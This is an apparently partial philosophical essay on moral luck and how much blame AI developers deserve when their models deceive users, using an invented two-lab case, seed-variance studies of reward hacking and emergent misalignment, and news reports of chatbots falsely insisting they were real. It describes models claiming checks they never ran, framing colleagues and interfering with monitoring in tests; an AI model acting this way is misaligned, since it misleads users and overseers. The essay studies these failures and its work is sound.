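# Moral luck and blame among AI developers whose models deceive

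## The problem of two equally careless developers and one injury

Moral luck is a puzzle about blame. Most people agree that nobody deserves blame for what they couldn't control. Yet most people also blame a careless person more when the carelessness hurts someone, even though whether it does is often a matter of chance. The standard examples are drivers and failed assassins. AI developers are a newer example, because their models sometimes deceive users, and the harm that follows depends a good deal on who the user is and what they do next.

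Suppose two companies, Lab A and Lab B, train their chatbots in the same way, put the same effort into testing them and release them to similar numbers of similar users. Both should have taken more care. When asked to look something up, each model sometimes reports a check that it never ran, and both do this at the same rate. One user of Lab A's model asks whether two medicines are safe together. The model falsely replies that it has checked and found no problem, and the user takes both and ends up in intensive care. Users of Lab B's model get the same kind of false assurance, but their medicines happen not to interact, or a pharmacist catches the mistake. Someone judging the two companies, such as a regulator or a juror, has to decide whether Lab A deserves more blame than Lab B.

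Blameworthiness is how much blame an agent deserves, which can differ from how much the agent receives. Lab A will almost certainly receive more blame, because injuries make news, unlike false assurances that came to nothing. No one disputes that things also went worse for Lab A's user. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) separates judgments about how good or bad a state of affairs is from judgments about the rightness of an act, a person's character, and blame. A judge can therefore call the injury terrible without having decided how much blame Lab A deserves.

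### The control principle and the judgements that conflict with it

The argument for equal blame starts from the control principle, which holds that people are open to moral judgement only to the extent that what they are judged for depends on factors they control. A corollary is that two people deserve the same moral judgement if they differ only in factors that neither could control.

Both claims fit many everyday reactions. If a woman steps on someone's toes because a third person pushed her, people stop wanting to blame her once they learn about the push. If two drivers take every precaution, and one hits and kills a dog that runs out in front of the car, hardly anyone thinks that driver should be judged more harshly than the other.

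Thomas Nagel's *Moral Luck* (1979) describes a driver who has not had his brakes checked recently. If a child runs into the road and the driver cannot stop in time, he will blame himself for the child's death. If no child appears, he will have only a minor lapse to reproach himself for. If there were two such drivers, both ordinarily conscientious and with the same neglected brakes, and only one killed a child, their negligence would be identical, and neither would have had any control over where children run. Most people would still judge the driver who killed the child more severely, and he would probably agree with them.

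The pattern continues when the fault is greater. A drunk driver who swerves onto an empty pavement commits a far less serious offence than one who swerves into pedestrians. Attempted murder carries a lighter penalty than murder, even if the victim survived only because a bird flew into the bullet's path.

Lab A is like the driver who hit the child. Under the corollary, a judge should treat the two labs alike, but people ordinarily judge Lab A more harshly. A solution must reject the corollary, reject the ordinary judgement, or show that the two are compatible.

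It is tempting to throw out the control principle as a generalisation that the brakes case refutes. Nagel thought this too quick. In his view the principle is more than a rule that someone drew from a few easy cases, because it goes on persuading people in new ones: once they notice how much depended on the child's path, the extra blame itself begins to look unfair. The opposite course, giving up every judgement that chance has touched, turns out to be very expensive, because chance gets in at so many points. Nagel distinguished four kinds of luck:

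- Resultant luck is luck in how one's conduct turns out.
- Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations one faces, and so in which moral tests one has the chance to pass or fail.
- Constitutive luck is luck in the kind of person one is, including one's temperament and abilities.
- Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determine what one does, which is more or less the old problem of free will.

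The case of the two labs is mainly one of resultant luck. The labs made the same choices under the same pressures and ended up with models that have the same flaw. The difference arose after release, from one user's prescription. If the injury can rightly make Lab A more blameworthy than Lab B, then resultant moral luck exists. Real companies may also differ in how fierce their competitors are or how cautious their founders were, which would add circumstantial and constitutive luck.

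Defending Lab A by appeal to control could also excuse its carelessness. Lab A did not control which user would ask about which medicines, but it also did not fully control the market in which it was founded or its founders' habits of mind, and its carelessness grew partly out of those. If the principle is applied without limit, the area of legitimate moral judgement shrinks, in Nagel's phrase, "to an extensionless point". The defender therefore needs a reason why lack of control cancels the extra blame for the injury but not the blame for the carelessness. Many philosophers want to treat the kinds of luck differently, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls finding a principled way to do so a formidable task.

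### From Smith to Williams and Nagel

Adam Smith described this conflict in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), long before it had a name. He held that praise and blame belong in the end to the intention or feeling behind an act, because its consequences depend on fortune. He thought that everybody accepted this "equitable maxim" in the abstract, but that hardly anybody's feelings followed it in a particular case. His example was a man who throws a large stone over a wall into a public street without giving warning or caring where it lands. The man deserves some punishment even if he hits no one. If he kills a passer-by, the old law of Scotland allowed his execution, which Smith found excessive but not wholly foreign to natural feeling. Executing him for the throw alone would shock everyone, even though the throw is just as foolish in both cases. Smith called this an irregularity of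 sentiment. He sided with the maxim on what people deserve, but did not claim that the irregularity would go away.

Later in the century Immanuel Kant made the best-known case that morality is immune to luck, writing that a good will that achieves nothing would still shine like a jewel. The present debate began when Bernard Williams attacked that view in a 1976 paper. He introduced the term "moral luck" and expected it to sound like a contradiction. One of his examples was a blameless lorry driver who runs over a child. His main example was a painter, loosely modelled on Gauguin, who leaves his family in severe hardship to pursue his art. Williams claimed that only success could justify the choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* disputes this, arguing that whether a decision was justified depends on what the painter had reason to believe when he made it.

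Nagel's essay began as a reply to Williams. Nagel objected that the painter's feelings about his choice might depend on success without being moral feelings, and he moved the discussion to blame for ordinary negligence. This version of the problem applies to the two labs. The question is how much blame each lab deserves for the carelessness they share, not whether Lab B's clean record justified it.

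### Deception by a model, negligence by its developer

Here, a model deceives when its output gives a user a false belief and comes from a stable tendency of the model, whether or not the model can be said to intend it. Philosophers disagree about whether deception requires intent. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) recounts that many of them found the traditional definition, causing someone to believe what is false, too broad because it includes honest mistakes. Some therefore require an intention to mislead, while others allow that a person can deceive without believing that what they convey is false.

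Researchers who study AI systems often define deception without requiring intention. In their survey *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025) say a system deceives when its signal leads someone to a belief that differs from the system's own, the person acts reasonably on that belief, and the action actually or potentially benefits the system. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) counts an algorithm as deceptive if it causes someone to accept a falsehood but does not itself operate as though the falsehood were true. The definition used here is looser than either because it requires no gain and no mismatch with anything inside the model. It therefore includes some repeated errors that Chen and colleagues would class as hallucination, meaning false or unfaithful output that reflects a lack of capability.

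Deception requires a stable tendency, as a thought experiment in Shkolnikov's *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows. In it, a system flips one fair coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time the system will trade and deny it, which looks like a cover-up, although nothing in the system picks the denial because it misleads. Shkolnikov adds that loading the coins would still not give the system an intention to deceive. That seems right, but the loaded coins are the more interesting case for judging developers, because somebody either loaded them or failed to notice that they were loaded.

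No one at Lab A told the injured user anything false. Any fault lies in the developer's earlier decisions about what data and reward to use, how thoroughly to check for problems, and when to release the model. Chen and colleagues trace deceptive tendencies partly to training. A model can imitate deception in its data, learn from a reward that measures the wrong thing, or pick up a goal that carries over badly to new situations. The habit of reporting checks that never happened could easily arise from a badly chosen reward. Suppose the people or programs grading the model see only its final reports and give high marks to those that sound thorough. A report of an imaginary check then earns as much as a report of a real one, and training reinforces both.

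Shkolnikov compares a model to a person who reads out a misleading script. The listener may be deceived, but the strategy came from the script. Lab A's choices produced the script, possibly without anyone intending it, so Lab A's fault is closer to that of the driver who neglects his brakes than to a liar's.

That kind of fault is called negligence, which means failing to take the care that a reasonable developer would have taken against a foreseeable risk. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a standard summary of American law on civil injuries that appears in H2O's *Breach of Duty*, lists three main factors in deciding whether someone was negligent: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of taking precautions.

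A developer in 2026 cannot easily claim that a model's deception came as a surprise. Dataconomy's *OpenAI research finds AI models can scheme and deliberately deceive users* (2025) reports that OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba acknowledged ChatGPT was well known to show "petty forms of deception", such as claiming to have done a great job on a website it was asked to build. Developers can also check a model's behaviour before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, a public report from March 2026 on the testing of one model, describes a pilot check that used conversations representative of real traffic to estimate how often the model would show safety-relevant behaviours.

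Lab A did not foresee this user or these medicines. Whether that matters depends on how specific foresight has to be, and philosophers disagree about this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), some hold that a person is to blame for a consequence only if they believed that an event of just that kind might follow, while others hold that it is enough to believe that someone might get hurt. Only the second view leaves much room for blaming a company whose product answers questions on every subject. The same article discusses a gym employee who presses what he takes to be a light switch, starts a treadmill and breaks a woman's arm. His ignorance would seem to excuse him if he had not thrown away the operating booklet unread. A lab that does not know how often its model deceives because it skipped the tests for deception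 is in much the same position.

Smith distinguished three grades of negligence, and Lab A and Lab B belong in the middle one. In the worst grade, a person shows contempt for other people's safety, as the man with the stone does. In the middle grade, a person means no harm and treats his neighbours as he treats himself, but is less careful than he ought to be, and deserves some censure but no punishment. In the mildest grade, a person merely lacks an anxious timidity about every possible consequence, and nobody would criticise him if nothing went wrong. If the labs had lacked only this excessive caution, they would share no fault for the injury to aggravate.

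Some philosophers, including Larry Alexander, Kim Ferzan and Stephen Morse, deny that anyone is culpable for a risk they were unaware of. *A Comment on Alexander, Ferzan and Morse* (2009) sets out their position. The question about two merely negligent labs arises only if this position is wrong.

### Blaming a company

The drivers in the standard examples are people, but Lab A is a company, which might be a problem. Nagel remarks that moral judgement "takes only a certain kind of object", because blaming someone means judging that person, not just regretting what happened. Smith was stricter about resentment. Its proper object must have caused the pain, must have done so with an intention that others disapprove of, and must be able to feel. People kick the stone that hurts them and then feel foolish. A company can cause pain and perhaps have intentions, but it fails the last condition because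 it feels nothing.

Blame for Lab A can be read as shorthand for blame on the people who chose the reward, cut the testing or approved the release. The company can also be seen as an agent of a sort, since it has settled ways of gathering, weighing and acting on evidence, and these can work badly even when no single employee did anything very wrong. From here on, to blame Lab A is to judge that the decisions its staff took on its behalf fell short of reasonable care, and that the company should acknowledge this and change. Smith thought that when we resent someone, we chiefly want them to recognise the wrong and repent of it. A company cannot feel remorse, but it can admit a fault and train its next model differently. Readers who think that only feeling beings deserve blame can take the shorthand view throughout.

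The comparison also holds for individual employees, because anyone at Lab A who deserves blame for the careless training has a counterpart at Lab B who did the same thing. Dividing the blame among them is hard, but the right division is the same at both labs.

### The order of the judge's work

A judge who works backwards from the injury will find fault with nearly everything Lab A did, so it is better to start with the training. The judge should first trace where chance entered between the training run and the injury, because a difference that came from somebody's choice raises no problem of luck. The judge should then compare how much care the two labs took. They took equal care by assumption in the example, but a real judge has to find out, and if Lab A was more careless, it deserves more blame for that reason alone.

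The judge has to decide whether the injury itself adds to Lab A's blame only if both labs took equal care and chance explains the difference in outcome. Repair and penalty are a separate, later decision, since Lab A may owe its injured user something that Lab B owes to nobody, even if the two are equally to blame. The judge considers the industry as a whole last. When many developers run the same risk with many millions of users, an injury somewhere is almost certain, and chance determines little more than whose model is involved.

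## The steps from a training run to an injury, and where chance enters

Lab A's user ended up in intensive care after a sequence of seven steps. Lab A chose a training recipe, the recipe produced a model, and a user began using the model. The model gave the user a false output, and the user believed it, acted on it and came to harm. Lab A had a great deal of control over the recipe and almost none over how two medicines react in one person's body. Its control doesn't decrease evenly between those steps, so a judge has to look at each step separately.

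### What the developer controls at each step

The recipe covers everything the developer specifies in advance: the data, the reward, and the order and length of the training stages. These choices affect deception directly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment on four open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Adding misaligned samples to their training data made all four give dishonest and deceptive replies more often, and even small, plausible-sounding errors could have this effect on a model. A developer can't read all of its data, but it decides where the data comes from and how much of it to check.

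The same training recipe can produce different models, because training usually starts from random numbers and goes through the data in random order. A developer cannot pick the outcome in advance, but it can inspect the result. OpenAI says it puts each candidate model through sets of test questions, spot checks and expert testing before release. A developer that finds a run has gone badly can train the model again or hold it back.

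The developer then decides who may use the model and where it appears, such as in a search box or among private messages from friends, but not which individuals actually use it or what they ask.

A user who asks the same question twice may get different answers because, as OpenAI tells its users, a model's responses are partly random. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) gave models dilemmas and sampled five separate chains of reasoning for each one. Many answers that first favored deception became honest in the other samples, while honest answers seldom changed. Advice on a dilemma differs from a false report of a check, but if the pattern carries over, Lab A's user might have got the truth by asking again. The developer can change the odds of a false answer by reducing the randomness or adding a second program that checks claims before the user sees them, but it doesn't choose which answer a particular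 user gets.

Whether the user believes the output depends partly on the developer, who decides how confident the replies sound, whether a warning stays on the screen and what the advertising promises. It also depends on what the user already knows and on who else is around to object. On dangerous matters, the developer can use the model's replies to urge people to ask a pharmacist before they act. After that, the outcome depends on what the user and the people nearby do, and on how the user's body reacts.

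Users who rely on a model are also subject to luck. Suppose a woman asks about the medicines on behalf of her elderly father and then gives him the tablets. People may blame her for trusting a chatbot, and how much they blame her will probably depend on whether the answer, which she had no way to check, turned out to be true. Philosophers call such cases technological moral luck. The term identifies technology as the source of the chance, whether the chance affects someone's results, circumstances or character, so it doesn't add a fifth kind of luck to Nagel's four. People who follow a machine's advice usually can't weigh its reasons, so the more control one requires before holding people responsible, the more of these decisions become matters of luck. Lab A's record, in turn, depends on what strangers do with its model's answers.

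### How far models from one recipe differ

People at OpenAI have disagreed about how much luck matters in a training run. One researcher, quoted in Willison (2024), thought that nearly every large enough model "converges to the same point" if it trains on the same data for long enough, so its behaviour depends only on the data. A developer there who goes by Roon thinks a model's personality can shift with every run even if the data stays the same, according to The Decoder's *Why GPT-4o's "personality" can't be recreated*. Both could be partly right, because two models might know the same facts and get similar exam scores but differ in how readily they mislead people.

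Direct evidence is scarce because training is expensive. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that researchers usually run an experiment only once. The most relevant exception is *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers gave open models programming tasks with loopholes so that they learned reward hacking, or earning the reward by cheating the test instead of solving the problem. They trained each model twice, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a computer's "random" choices, and then looked for misbehaviour outside those tasks.

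In one of their tests, the model plays a trading assistant at a firm that will expand the assistant's role if one more human manager is found to have broken securities rules. The model can fabricate a violation and frame an innocent colleague. Two runs of a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) misbehaved in this test 65% and 39% of the time. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the figures were 25% and 15%.

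Neither run was worse on every test. The 7-billion-parameter run that framed colleagues more often was less likely to interfere with a monitoring system in another test, at 4% against 10% for the other run. Averaged over all the tests, the two runs were fairly close.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated their runs more often, on a 70-billion-parameter model. They trained it to reward hack five times with one recipe and four times with another. In the second recipe, they first trained the model on some 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, hoping this would stop the cheating from spreading into worse behaviour. They averaged each run's scores on ten measures, including the test with the framed colleague and a measure of deceiving users unprompted, with higher scores meaning worse behaviour. The first recipe gave averages from 0.25 to 0.36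 and the second from 0.37 to 0.55, so within each recipe the worst run scored about one and a half times as high as the best. Every run of the second recipe scored worse than every run of the first, so the documents had made the behaviour worse, and the choice of recipe mattered more than the luck of the run.

Some models seem to be near a tipping point. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models, giving the finished models further training on the narrow task of writing insecure code. They used two random seeds per model and tested for misbehaviour on unrelated prompts, some of them about deception. Two models became clearly misaligned with both seeds and three with only one, though this count overstates the effect of the seed. For one of the three, alignment fell by 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one seed and by 2.06 with the other,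 and only the larger drop was statistically significant.

Some of the apparent difference between runs is also noise in the tests. When *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the training schedule, the gaps between the resulting models shrank as the evaluation samples grew, and the schedule mattered little. Fraser and colleagues got different safety scores when they tested the same model several times. They also fine-tuned models with five different seeds, and in the most extreme case, a model's score for complying with unsafe requests was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

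Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns from the rewards they earn, probably adds more luck. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) suggests that a different random seed leads the model to try different answers, which earn different rewards, even on the same training data. It found only small differences in models' political leanings across three seeds. But in *Why2Speak* (2026), a measure of how much a model's stated reasoning affects its actions varied more between repeated runs than between two reward schemes. Under one scheme, the effect was positive in two runs and negative in the third.

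A sensible precaution can go wrong by chance. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) studied methods of training a model to agree with itself. The method that reduced reward hacking most on average still increased it in roughly a fifth of runs.

Only a few of these measures concern deception specifically, and none of the experiments repeated the full training of a commercial chatbot or counted deceptions of real users. In many of them, the researchers set out to make the models misbehave. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a general breakdown of the causes of variation, though it covers failures to refuse harmful requests. It attributes 49% of the variation in small models' failure rates to the data, 32% to chance in the initial training run and 19% to the order of examples in later training.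 Two equally careful labs would probably end up with somewhat different rates of deception, but nobody can yet say how different.

### Why an unlucky training run counts as resultant luck

An unlucky training run is not constitutive luck for the lab, because the tendency to deceive, though it looks like a trait of character, belongs to the model. The seed changes nothing about the lab's own habits, priorities or willingness to take risks. If the model were itself a moral agent, the seed would be part of its constitutive luck, much as genes are for a person.

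Everything a lab did before starting a training run would have been the same under another random seed. The difference in the model arises afterwards, as a consequence of what the lab did, so the luck is resultant. Similarly, a foundry that pours two castings by the same process may find a hidden crack in only one of them. The crack is part of that casting, but for the foundry it is a result of how the pouring went.

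After the training run, the lab still has to decide whether to release the model. If it tests the model properly, an unlucky run forces it to choose between a costly delay and a release it knows to be dangerous. A luckier lab never faces that temptation, so this is circumstantial luck. If the lab releases the model anyway, it commits a further fault and can't blame the whole outcome on the random seed. A lab that skips the tests acts the same way whether the run went well or badly, so its luck remains purely resultant.

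A developer also has partial control over how much it is exposed to this luck. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models at regular points in a run of about 40 steps and tested each copy. In one large model, misalignment appeared after step 24 with one seed and after step 12 with the other. A developer that always stopped at step 20 would therefore have got an aligned or a misaligned model depending on the seed, while testing the saved copies would have allowed it to stop in time in both runs. Stopping at step 12 kept only 75% of the model's skill at the task, but in five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping in time kept at least 90%.

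Lab A and Lab B have models that deceive at the same rate, so this particular luck doesn't affect the comparison between them. Real labs' models are unlikely to match so exactly. A judge who learns that one company's model deceives more often than another's has reason to look into that company's training and testing, but doesn't yet know that the company was more careless.

### Two people who set out to meet someone who did not exist

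Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, had never regained his full mental focus after a stroke and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. Horwitz (2025) reports in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* that he exchanged Facebook messages with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta had created. The chatbot flirted with him and proposed a meeting. When he asked repeatedly whether it was real, it answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" and gave him an address in New York and a door code. On the evening of 25 March 2025, he was hurrying in the dark with a suitcase to catch a train when he fell near a car park and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

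Bond (2026), in *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her*, reports that Micky Small, a 53-year-old screenwriter in California, was using ChatGPT to work on her scripts that same spring when it began to produce messages about her past lives. She asked it many times whether this was real, and it always said it was. It named a time and a beach where her soulmate would be waiting. Small dressed up, went there at sunset on 27 April and stood in the cold until she gave up. The chatbot then promised a meeting at a Los Angeles bookshop on 24 May at 3:14 p.m. Again she went and nobody came. She was devastated and later worked through the episode with a therapist, but she was not physically hurt.

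The two cases are similar until the last few steps, which largely account for the difference between Small's distress and Wongbandue's death. Both chatbots named a place where someone would be waiting. Both users had doubts and asked whether it was real, and both set out after the chatbots assured them that it was. Wongbandue might easily have kept his footing, reached New York, found no one and come home as distressed as Small did. Small might have had an accident on the way to the beach. Her distress was still a real harm, and whether people are also wronged when a model deceives them without hurting them is a separate question.

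Chance was only part of the reason the two outcomes differed. Wongbandue's age and confusion made a hurried journey at night more dangerous for him than an outing to the beach was for Small. Meta did not choose him, but it had placed its personas in a messaging service that a huge number of people use, and some of them were bound to be old and confused. Other people also had opportunities to stop him. His wife hid his phone, his daughter tried to talk him out of going, and his son called the police, who told the family that they couldn't stop him.

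The reports do not show that Meta and OpenAI were equally careful. Horwitz saw an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages on what its chatbots were allowed to do. It did not bar them from telling users they were real people or from proposing to meet them. Wongbandue's chat had a warning at the top that the messages were generated by AI, but the first few messages pushed it off the screen. Two people told Horwitz that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had scolded managers for being too cautious with the digital companions.

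Bond had no comparable inside information about OpenAI. The company told her that it had trained its models to respond with care, and that a newer one was better at recognising distress. OpenAI had itself criticised GPT-4o, the model Small was using, for being too sycophantic, or eager to please. The products also differed, since Meta had designed a persona to pose as an older sister, whereas Small's writing assistant gradually took on its role during conversations that came to fill ten hours a day. The evidence against Meta is more damaging, but it is also much more detailed, so we can't use it to rank the two companies. The cases of Wongbandue and Small show how chance affects the last steps before an injury, but to compare developers who took equal care, we have to return to the invented labs.

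### What happens over 200 million conversations

Suppose each lab's model has 200 million conversations, and one in 10,000 contains a serious deception. Of those 20,000 deceptions, users act on one in 100 in a dangerous matter, and one in 200 of these 200 cases ends in a serious injury. The expected harm, meaning the average number of serious injuries, is therefore one per lab. The figures are made up, but they show how a common fault can lead to a rare injury.

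When the average is one injury per lab, a given lab may have none, one or several. Each conversation has a 1 in 200 million chance of ending in an injury, so the probability that all 200 million of a lab's conversations end without one is about 0.37. The Poisson distribution describes counts like this, where a great many independent events each have a tiny chance of happening. It gives the probability of each number of injuries from the average alone. The probability of none is *e*⁻ᵐ, where *m* is the average and *e* is about 2.718.

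Two identical labs can easily end up with different records. The probability that Lab A has at least one injury and Lab B has none is 0.63 × 0.37, or about 0.23. The reverse is just as likely, so the probability that exactly one lab avoids injuries is about 0.47. Chance alone can therefore explain the difference in records that the judge sees.

At ten times the use, the picture changes:

| | 200 million conversations | 2 billion conversations |
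|---|---|---|
| Serious deceptions | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Acted on in a dangerous matter | 200 | 2,000 |
| Expected serious injuries | 1 | 10 |
| Probability that a lab escapes all injury | 0.37 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| Probability that exactly one of two identical labs escapes | 0.47 | about 1 in 11,000 |
| Probability that two identical labs have the same number of injuries | 0.31 | 0.09 |

With 2 billion conversations, someone will almost certainly get hurt, but who it is still depends on chance. Each conversation is exactly as risky as before, and nobody could have predicted which user would ask about the wrong two medicines. The exact number of injuries also depends on chance. A lab that expects 10 injuries will have between 5 and 15 about 90% of the time, and two identical labs will rarely have the same number.

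A developer's choices affect its expected harm. If Lab A had halved its rate of deception by testing more thoroughly, its expected harm at the smaller scale would have been half an injury, and its chance of causing no injuries would have risen from 0.37 to 0.61. An unlucky training run raises the expected harm. Suppose chance alone had made Lab A's model deceive one and a half times as often as Lab B's, about the ratio between the worst and best scores that Jose and Stastny got from a single recipe. Lab A's chance of causing no injuries would then have been 0.22. Scale is partly a choice too, since a company can release a model to a small group first and see what goes wrong.

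The calculation assumes that injuries happen independently, which isn't always realistic. A model might repeat a false assurance about popular medicines to thousands of people, causing clusters of injuries. If every harmful episode injured two people, the average number of injuries would stay the same, but there would be half as many episodes. A lab with 2 billion conversations would then have about a 1 in 150 chance of causing no injuries, instead of 1 in 22,000. With bigger clusters, it would take even more use to make an injury nearly certain.

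Under the original assumptions, a lab of that size can fairly blame bad luck for having thirteen injuries when its equally careless rival had seven, but not for having injuries at all.

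## Deceptions that lead to no injury

Comparing the labs by injuries alone assumes that injury is the only bad result. Lab B's model also gave 20,000 people a false belief about something serious, though none of them ended up in hospital. If the false belief was itself bad for them, Lab B had bad results too, and the two labs' results differ less than their injury counts suggest.

### Failed and successful deceptions

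The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) follows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle in treating "deceive" as a success word. A girl who falsely tells a friend that she has no homework is lying even if the friend doesn't believe her, but she has deceived the friend only if the friend believes her.

Whether a lie deceives someone can depend on luck. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, guards ask a prisoner where his comrade is, and he says the cemetery, believing this is false. The comrade happens to be hiding there, and the guards catch him, so the prisoner's lie did not deceive them about the hiding place.

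Lab B's users were lucky in a similar way. A woman whose two medicines don't interact ends up correctly believing that they are safe together. But she also falsely believes that the model checked, so it has still deceived her. The deception fails completely only if she doesn't believe the report.

Suppose two identical labs each have a model that gives 25,000 serious false reports, of which users believe four in five. Chance affects which reports succeed, even before anyone takes a tablet, because success depends on who asks and how wary they are. But chance makes little difference to the total. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the labs will be within 400 successful deceptions of each other, or 2%, about 95% of the time. Serious injuries are so rare that chance can easily determine whether a lab's model causes one or none.

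### Harm

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, judged acts by their effects on people's happiness. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he examined offences involving falsehood, such as forgery, perjury and impersonation, and found no separate wrong common to them. A falsehood without material effects, he wrote, "can never, upon the principle of utility, constitute any offence at all". In his view, a falsehood is an offence only if it damages something else, such as someone's person, property or reputation. He thought people list falsehoods as separate offences mainly because of how they talk.

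On this account, Lab B has done almost nothing wrong to anyone. About 200 of its users ran a risk but were not injured. Others may have lost some time, money or sleep, but Lab A's users presumably lost just as much. Distress counts too, so a utilitarian can say that ChatGPT harmed Micky Small when it sent her to meet a soulmate who did not exist. If these small losses are roughly equal, the only difference between the labs is still that one of Lab A's users is in intensive care and none of Lab B's are.

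A utilitarian can still criticise Lab B for running a practice with an expected harm of one serious injury. But that criticism applies equally to Lab A, which ran the same practice, and it doesn't give Lab B's uninjured users grounds to complain about what happened to them.

The harm account has stranger implications when a deception does some good. Suppose one of Lab B's users badly needs both medicines and would have stopped taking one if the model had reported that it hadn't checked. The false report leaves her better off, so on Bentham's view she has nothing to complain about. Many people in her position would still be angry to learn that the report was false.

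### Interference with the user's own judgement

In *What's Wrong With Lying?*, Christine Korsgaard explains this anger with an argument from Immanuel Kant. People have a right to decide about their own lives simply because the lives are theirs, even if somebody else would decide better. To use that right, they need power over their own actions, which force takes away, and knowledge of what is going on, which lies take away.

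One of Korsgaard's examples is a man who borrows $50 and promises to pay it back next week, knowing that he can't. The lender thinks she is making a short loan, so she never gets to decide whether to give him the money. Korsgaard argues that this wrongs the lender even if she would have given it to him anyway. Korsgaard compares it to stealing someone's voter registration card and voting in their place, which is wrong even if the thief votes for the candidate the owner preferred.

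A user of Lab B's model has to decide whether to take the tablets tonight or ring a pharmacist first. The false report hides from her that nobody has checked them, which matters to her choice. Even if the tablets turn out to be harmless, she didn't get to decide whether to take them unchecked. If Korsgaard's argument applies to models, each lab has wronged about 20,000 people, and the two labs differ by one injury.

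That injury still matters a great deal. The user in intensive care can complain of being deceived, like everyone else the model deceived, and also has a much more serious complaint about being injured. A follower of Kant can take the injury into account too, since Kant held liars responsible even for consequences they could not have foreseen.

### The objection that nobody meant to deceive

The liars in Korsgaard's examples all intend to deceive. The borrower treats the lender as a tool because he says whatever he thinks will get him the money. Nobody at either lab chose a false report for its effect on a user, and the model may not have done so either.

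Philosophers who think that deception requires intent wouldn't call this deception. An objector can therefore say that the labs at most exposed their users to error, much as a publisher does by selling a badly proofread atlas. Even if we call the false reports "misleading" instead of "deceptive", the judge still needs to know whether the users have a complaint. If they don't, only their losses count, and the gap between the labs is as wide as it was on Bentham's account.

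People can violate a right without causing any loss. Suppose a man lets himself into a stranger's house while she is at work, naps in her bed and leaves everything as he found it. She never finds out. He has still wronged her, because it was up to her who came in. The example comes from Arthur Ripstein's *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006). He argues that the harm principle, which allows the state to restrict conduct only to prevent harm to others, misses a class of familiar wrongs.

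Courts have long taken a similar view of land. In the American case *Dougherty v. Stepp*, which *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms* reprints, a man surveyed someone else's unfenced land without marking any trees. The court held that the entry itself was the trespass, and that marking trees would have changed only the degree of injury. Bentham's supporters could reply that the judge still presumed some damage, if only to the grass. The nap is a better example because it involves no damage, even to grass.

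But the trespass examples answer only half of the objection, because the man who took the nap and the man who surveyed the land both entered the property on purpose. If a careful motorist skids onto a lawn and leaves no mark, it is much less obvious that he has violated anyone's rights. A negligent developer seems more like the motorist, since it didn't intend its model to say anything false.

But the labs did intend users to believe their models' answers and act on them. They built the models to answer questions and offered them to the public for that purpose. The court in *Dougherty* would not excuse a man's deliberate entry onto land just because he wrongly claimed to own it. A lab that deliberately invites people to rely on its answers also can't excuse itself just by saying it never intended the false ones. It had a duty to take reasonable care that when its model reported a check, the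 check had taken place.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comes close to the labs' position. Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, but he convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. Some philosophers say he has deceived her even though he never believed the bridge was unsafe. Michael intended Gertrude to hold that particular belief, whereas the labs only intended their users to believe the models' answers in general. But a developer in 2026 has good reason to expect some of those answers to be false, even if it can't say which.

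The reply succeeds, but the wrong it identifies is less serious than the one Korsgaard had in mind. A patient can reasonably resent a pharmacist who lies about checking her prescription more than one who carelessly reads out the wrong record. The wrong also depends on the developer having invited users to rely on the model. A developer that told its users, clearly and at the right moment, that its model reports checks it never made would have a much better defence than one that buried the warning in its terms of service.

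An objector might add that the labs owed this care to everyone who used their models, so they failed all of them, including those who got true answers. That may be right, but it wouldn't be a reason to blame one lab more than another, because the labs had similar numbers of users and took the same care.

### Users who cannot judge for themselves

The right to judge for oneself gives the least protection to people who can't easily do so. Hugo Grotius, a seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, counted a falsehood as a lie only if it violated the hearer's freedom to judge. He concluded that nobody can lie to children or the insane, who in his view lack that freedom. On this account, Thongbue Wongbandue, who set out to meet a chatbot after years of impaired concentration, might have had a weaker complaint than a healthy man, which seems backwards. Korsgaard's less harsh version allows lies to severely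 incapacitated people only for their own good, and the chatbot's invitation to New York wasn't for Wongbandue's good.

Victor Tadros (2011) thinks the criminal law needs both a principle based on people's sovereignty over their own lives and one based on harm. He argues that sovereignty alone gives an unattractive account of why the law should protect people who lack the capacity for it, and that harm alone fails in other cases. Someone judging the two labs can also use both principles, and count the deception and the injury as separate wrongs to the same user.

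### Damage to trust

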